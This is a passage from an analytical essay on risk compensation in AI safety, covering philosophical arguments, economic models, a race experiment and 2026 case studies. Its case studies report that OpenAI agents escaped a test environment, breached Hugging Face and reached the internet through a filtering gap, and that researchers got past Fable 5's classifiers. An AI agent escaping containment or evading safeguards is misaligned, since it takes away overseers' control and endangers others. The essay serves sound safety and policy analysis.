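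Cappelen and his co-authors consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. The three philosophers answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control, which destruction doesn't. They add that if AI itself provides the protection, a brief period in which its power to harm exceeds its power to protect could be enough for a disaster.

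These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make failure certain. If the yearly chance of a disaster started at 10% and halved every year, no year would be perfectly safe, yet the chance of ever having a disaster would be only about 19%. For disaster to be certain, the yearly chance would have to stop falling at some minimum. Even then, with a minimum of 0.1%, the average wait for a disaster would be about a thousand years, and the argument leaves out the value of those years. In a reply to critics of a related paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their doubts about alignment, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

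Mitigation means softening the fall, as a net would, instead of preventing it. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that repairing damage is usually harder than preventing it, and that repair cannot bring back the dead. Mitigation might also spread failures over a wider range of dates, and the extra harm from later failures could outweigh the harm avoided by earlier ones. However, they accept ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs and concede that fixing handles to the cliff could be "a great idea", since handles make a fall both less likely and less severe. Much safety work may be more like handles than chalk in this respect.

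Holism is the most damaging reply, because if it is right, the first failure may be the wrong thing to measure. The three philosophers themselves imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but of course we should save it. They answer that AI is less clear-cut, because an early disaster might make a later one less likely, for instance by prompting better precautions.

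That answer shows that the argument depends on people changing their behaviour after the first failure, though not before it. Refusing the chalk helps the climber only if her first fall ends the climb. If she starts again, she has broken bones and may still die later. Similarly, an early AI disaster is useful only if people respond by stopping or becoming much more careful.

Small failures can sometimes teach this lesson without serious harm. Guest and his co-authors suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023 without fixing its blatant misbehaviour, which alerted many people to the problem and did little damage. But a failure that kills 10,000 people does great harm even if it teaches the same lesson, and it might not be the last.

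The second premise has a limit too. If harm has a maximum, such as everyone's death, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. After that, delay can't make the failure worse, and it gives people more time to live. Cappelen and his co-authors accept that a maximum would limit the argument, but they doubt that there is one, because an AI could do worse things than kill everyone.

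Online commenters on the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues objected that the argument assumes its conclusion and overlooks a pause in AI development, which some safety advocates regard as the main safety measure. In the climbing analogy, a pause would stop the climb, which chalk doesn't do. The three philosophers mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view, so their argument may support a pause more than it supports giving up on safety.

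### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to limit capability or release, so that developers can't offset the safety gain by taking more risk. In Trammell's example, a rule that held *C* at 1 while safety work doubled would preserve the full rise in the probability of survival, from 0.61 to 0.78. Guest and his co-authors propose licences for risky systems, tight security around the files that would let someone else run them, and a "windfall clause" under which developers would share very large profits.

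Limits work much better when they bind everyone. If only one of the three companies in Gan's model slowed to the joint pace, its rivals would slow only a little, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slowed. Requiring companies to devote more computing power to safety is no substitute for limiting their speed. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the companies put all their remaining computing power into the race, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. Adding a common limit on speed lowers it to 4%.

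A safety rule can also backfire if it applies to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. A weak standard that covers only the second company can backfire, presumably because the first can then leave more of the safety work to the second. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance.

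Evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it behaves, help by correcting beliefs about risk. Suppose that with *S* = 2 and *k* = 1, Trammell's developer wrongly believes that twice as much safety work exists. It chooses *C* = 3 and expects a survival probability of 0.47, but the true probability is 0.22. An evaluation that corrected the mistake would lead it to lower *C* to 1, raising the probability to 0.61. If the developer had been too pessimistic, an accurate evaluation would encourage it to choose a higher *C*. Guest and his co-authors recommend outside auditors, who have less reason than the developer to find a system safe.

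Rivals also need to know about each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms may be willing to stop if each sees the other stop, but if they learn about each other too slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes.

Safety work can discourage compensation if it helps less capable systems more than highly capable ones. Suppose the extra work in Trammell's example doubles *S* only for systems up to *C* = 1 and leaves more capable ones as dangerous as before. The developer then has no reason to go beyond 1, and survival rises to 0.78 with no offset. Modeling Cooperation likewise finds that safety insights that don't carry over to higher performance reduce risk. But the most dangerous systems would be just as dangerous if someone built them anyway. Trammell also notes that developers may neglect safety work on systems still years from release, while work by others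 on a system about to be released may only replace what its developer would have done.

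## What AI developers and users have done

Showing that risk compensation has happened in AI requires evidence that a safety measure led someone to make a riskier choice, and an estimate of what they would have done without it. For seat belts, Cohen and Einav could compare states that passed laws at different times. AI companies make one-off decisions that nobody can rerun. In the best-documented case from 2026, Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5, there is good evidence that a safeguard led to the release, but nothing to compare it with. For the other decisions, there isn't good evidence that a safeguard led to the choice.

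### Are developers holding back?

Safety work can lead a developer to take more risk only if fear of disaster was holding the developer back. In 2024 Trammell thought safety concerns did little to limit developers, though he expected this to change if systems came to offer enormous benefits along with large risks. A commenter on his post agreed about the present but thought it plausible that developers would never hold back much, in which case safety work would not lead them to take more risk.

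By 2026 two leading developers had held back from releasing a model widely. In April Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave the model only to a group of organisations that defend important software. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release.

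OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, slowed down its training. In July its AI agents escaped from a secure test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. In September another agent got onto the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

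So developers were holding back more than in 2024, but only briefly. Anthropic's restriction lasted about two months and applied only to release, since the company had already built the model. Some of that delay might have happened anyway, because Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, and even in June Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to keep Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions. OpenAI's two pauses totaled less than four weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down when OpenAI did.

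OpenAI's pauses are risk compensation of the kind Tullock's spike illustrates, in which people take more care when they see more danger. The company learned that training was more dangerous than it had thought, so it did less of it. A company that responds to danger this way may also become less careful when it thinks the danger has passed.

### Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

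Anthropic tied the release to these safeguards. In April it said it hoped to offer such models to everyone once it could reliably prevent misuse. In its June announcement, it described the safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product head, gave Fortune the same reason (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The April statement is better evidence, because a company that has just released a powerful model has an obvious reason to credit its safeguards. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the release, and had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier.

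If this is compensation, the safeguards made Anthropic willing to release a model to the public that still has its dangerous skills, behind a filter that can fail. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

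Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, which led the US government to impose export controls three days after the launch. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and restored it on July 1 with a stricter classifier. Anthropic also found that weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

On the other reading, the safeguards worked as intended. People could use the model for ordinary work while its most dangerous skills stayed restricted, and making a product safe enough to release is a large part of what safety work is for. In Anthropic's tests, which didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tasks.

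These readings use different baselines. With the safeguards, the public release was much safer than it would have been without them, but it still added some risk compared with the arrangement in April. Calculating an offset doesn't help much here. The organisations that already had access were trusted, and Anthropic gave them a version with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. If access had stayed limited to them, the safeguards would have prevented almost no harm, so even a tiny risk from the public release could count as an offset of more than 100%. It is more useful to ask whether the benefits justify the added risk.

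Cause and effect are also harder to separate than with a seat-belt law. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, presumably because it wanted to release the model. If the work had failed, Anthropic might have kept waiting, or it might have released the model with weaker protection once rivals caught up. Without knowing which, we can't say how much risk the safeguards added or removed.

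### OpenAI's return to training

After July, OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and resumed some of the work. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the work was safe, had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face breach had been insufficient.

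This could be compensation based on a mistake. The new protections may have given OpenAI the confidence to resume, like the developer in Trammell's model who overestimates how much safety work exists. But OpenAI had been training advanced models with weaker isolation before July, so it may have gone back to the same activity with better protection. A driver who stops to have his brakes repaired compensates for the repair only if he then drives faster than before.

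It's hard to tell whether OpenAI did. Its models were becoming more capable anyway, and nobody knows how quickly they would have improved without the new controls. In September the company said it would resume only after confirming it had closed the gap and testing the system further. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Better containment was therefore a condition of resuming, but there's no good evidence that it led OpenAI to take more risk than it had before the pause.

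### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful to hackers. This cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The change doubled the model's failure rate but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

In November Moonshot published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. If the filter made the company comfortable doing so, this was risk compensation, and it is hard to undo. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 and fit a stricter classifier, but Moonshot can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

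However, Moonshot had also published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If it would have published this one anyway, the filter made the release somewhat safer, and no riskier choice offset that gain. That seems more likely, but we can't tell from Moonshot's aim of limiting misuse whether it would have withheld an unfiltered model. Without a comparison case, the evidence doesn't show that the filter led to a riskier choice.

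### A race in the laboratory

Because researchers can't rerun a company's decision, they can instead have many people play the part of a company and vary the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran a company in a two-company race. In each round, safe development moved the company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

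The player who got furthest won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Setback risk for a winner who plays this way |
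|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 51% |

Players chose unsafe development 58% of the time overall. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found no difference between them. They added the 10% group later.

Lowering the maximum from 60% to 10% works like a safety device, because it cuts the risk of the same choices by five sixths. Players in the 10% group chose unsafe development about 15% more often than those in the 60% group, which gives an offset of about 3% by the formula used for the imaginary town. Even that small response is uncertain. About 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and the difference in behaviour was not statistically significant in models that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

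The rules help explain why the level of risk mattered so little. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 points, including half of the 100-point prize. A single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so expected earnings rise to about 99 points.

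Players responded more clearly to their rivals. If a player had just chosen safe development, seeing the rival choose unsafe development nearly doubled the odds that the player would switch to unsafe development next.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being one step behind raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about a third when both players had just chosen safe development. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis, was not significant in another, and did not appear among players who had just chosen unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned any of these analyses in advance.

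The experiment therefore somewhat supports the idea that competition matters more than the level of danger, at least when the stakes are a few pounds. The players could lose only their own earnings, so it doesn't cover external risk, such as the danger an AI developer may pose to people who have no say in the race.

### People who supervise AI agents

Users can also compensate by checking an AI agent's work less carefully when they think the agent is safe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

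Experienced users of AI agents seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. They may be supervising less carefully, or just using their time better. The people who keep using an agent may also have trusted it more from the start. Because experience isn't a safety measure, this change can't show how people respond to one.

Fable 5 may encourage users to supervise less than they already do. Penn told Fortune that the model could work on very long projects, "potentially overnight", and that it was more deliberate about checking its own work. A user who goes to bed while it works is supervising it less, but might still end up with fewer mistakes. A company could measure how much reduced checking offsets the benefit of a new safeguard by giving it to some users before others, then comparing how much each group checks and how many harmful mistakes get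 through. Carmakers created a similar comparison by accident when they introduced driver-assistance systems on some versions of a model first.

### Other ways for safety efforts to backfire

Safety research can also increase danger by making AI systems more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this a capabilities externality. For example, researchers may try to make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, which also makes it more useful for many other things. Training a model on human preferences can have the same effect, because people prefer smarter models.

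Trammell uses that kind of training as a possible example of risk compensation because it makes models more reliable, so companies may feel comfortable releasing more capable ones. Both effects could occur at once, but a capabilities externality would make the model more capable even if the company's attitude to risk and release rules stayed the same.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how their methods affect general capability as well as safety. They show that systems can get better at detecting unusual inputs without becoming much more capable in general. Fable 5's classifiers and Moonshot's filter probably don't add much general capability either, since both limit what a model will or can do. Hendrycks and Mazeika also mention the worry that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy models earlier, which would be risk compensation.

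Safety standards can backfire in a different way if only careful companies follow them. The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that, without regulation, cautious developers will adopt new safeguards and slow down while reckless ones won't. The reckless developers then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, until they are far ahead. The danger rises because the least careful companies take the lead, even if no company becomes less careful. The post therefore recommends more work on policy and advocacy.

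The author thinks the weakest premise may be that caution slows developers down. OpenAI's experience partly supports this premise, since the company reported that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI introduced those measures after a security failure, which fits the author's caveat that careless developers may lose more time to failures than careful ones lose to precautions.

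*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* describes how a rule for one company can also lead another to do less safety work. When a weak standard covers only the specialists who adapt a general-purpose system, the system's developer can spend less on safety, knowing that the specialists will have to make up the difference. In one numerical example with three specialists, two of the finished products were less safe than without the rule. The developer did less because it could leave some of the cost of safety to the specialists, not because it felt protected.
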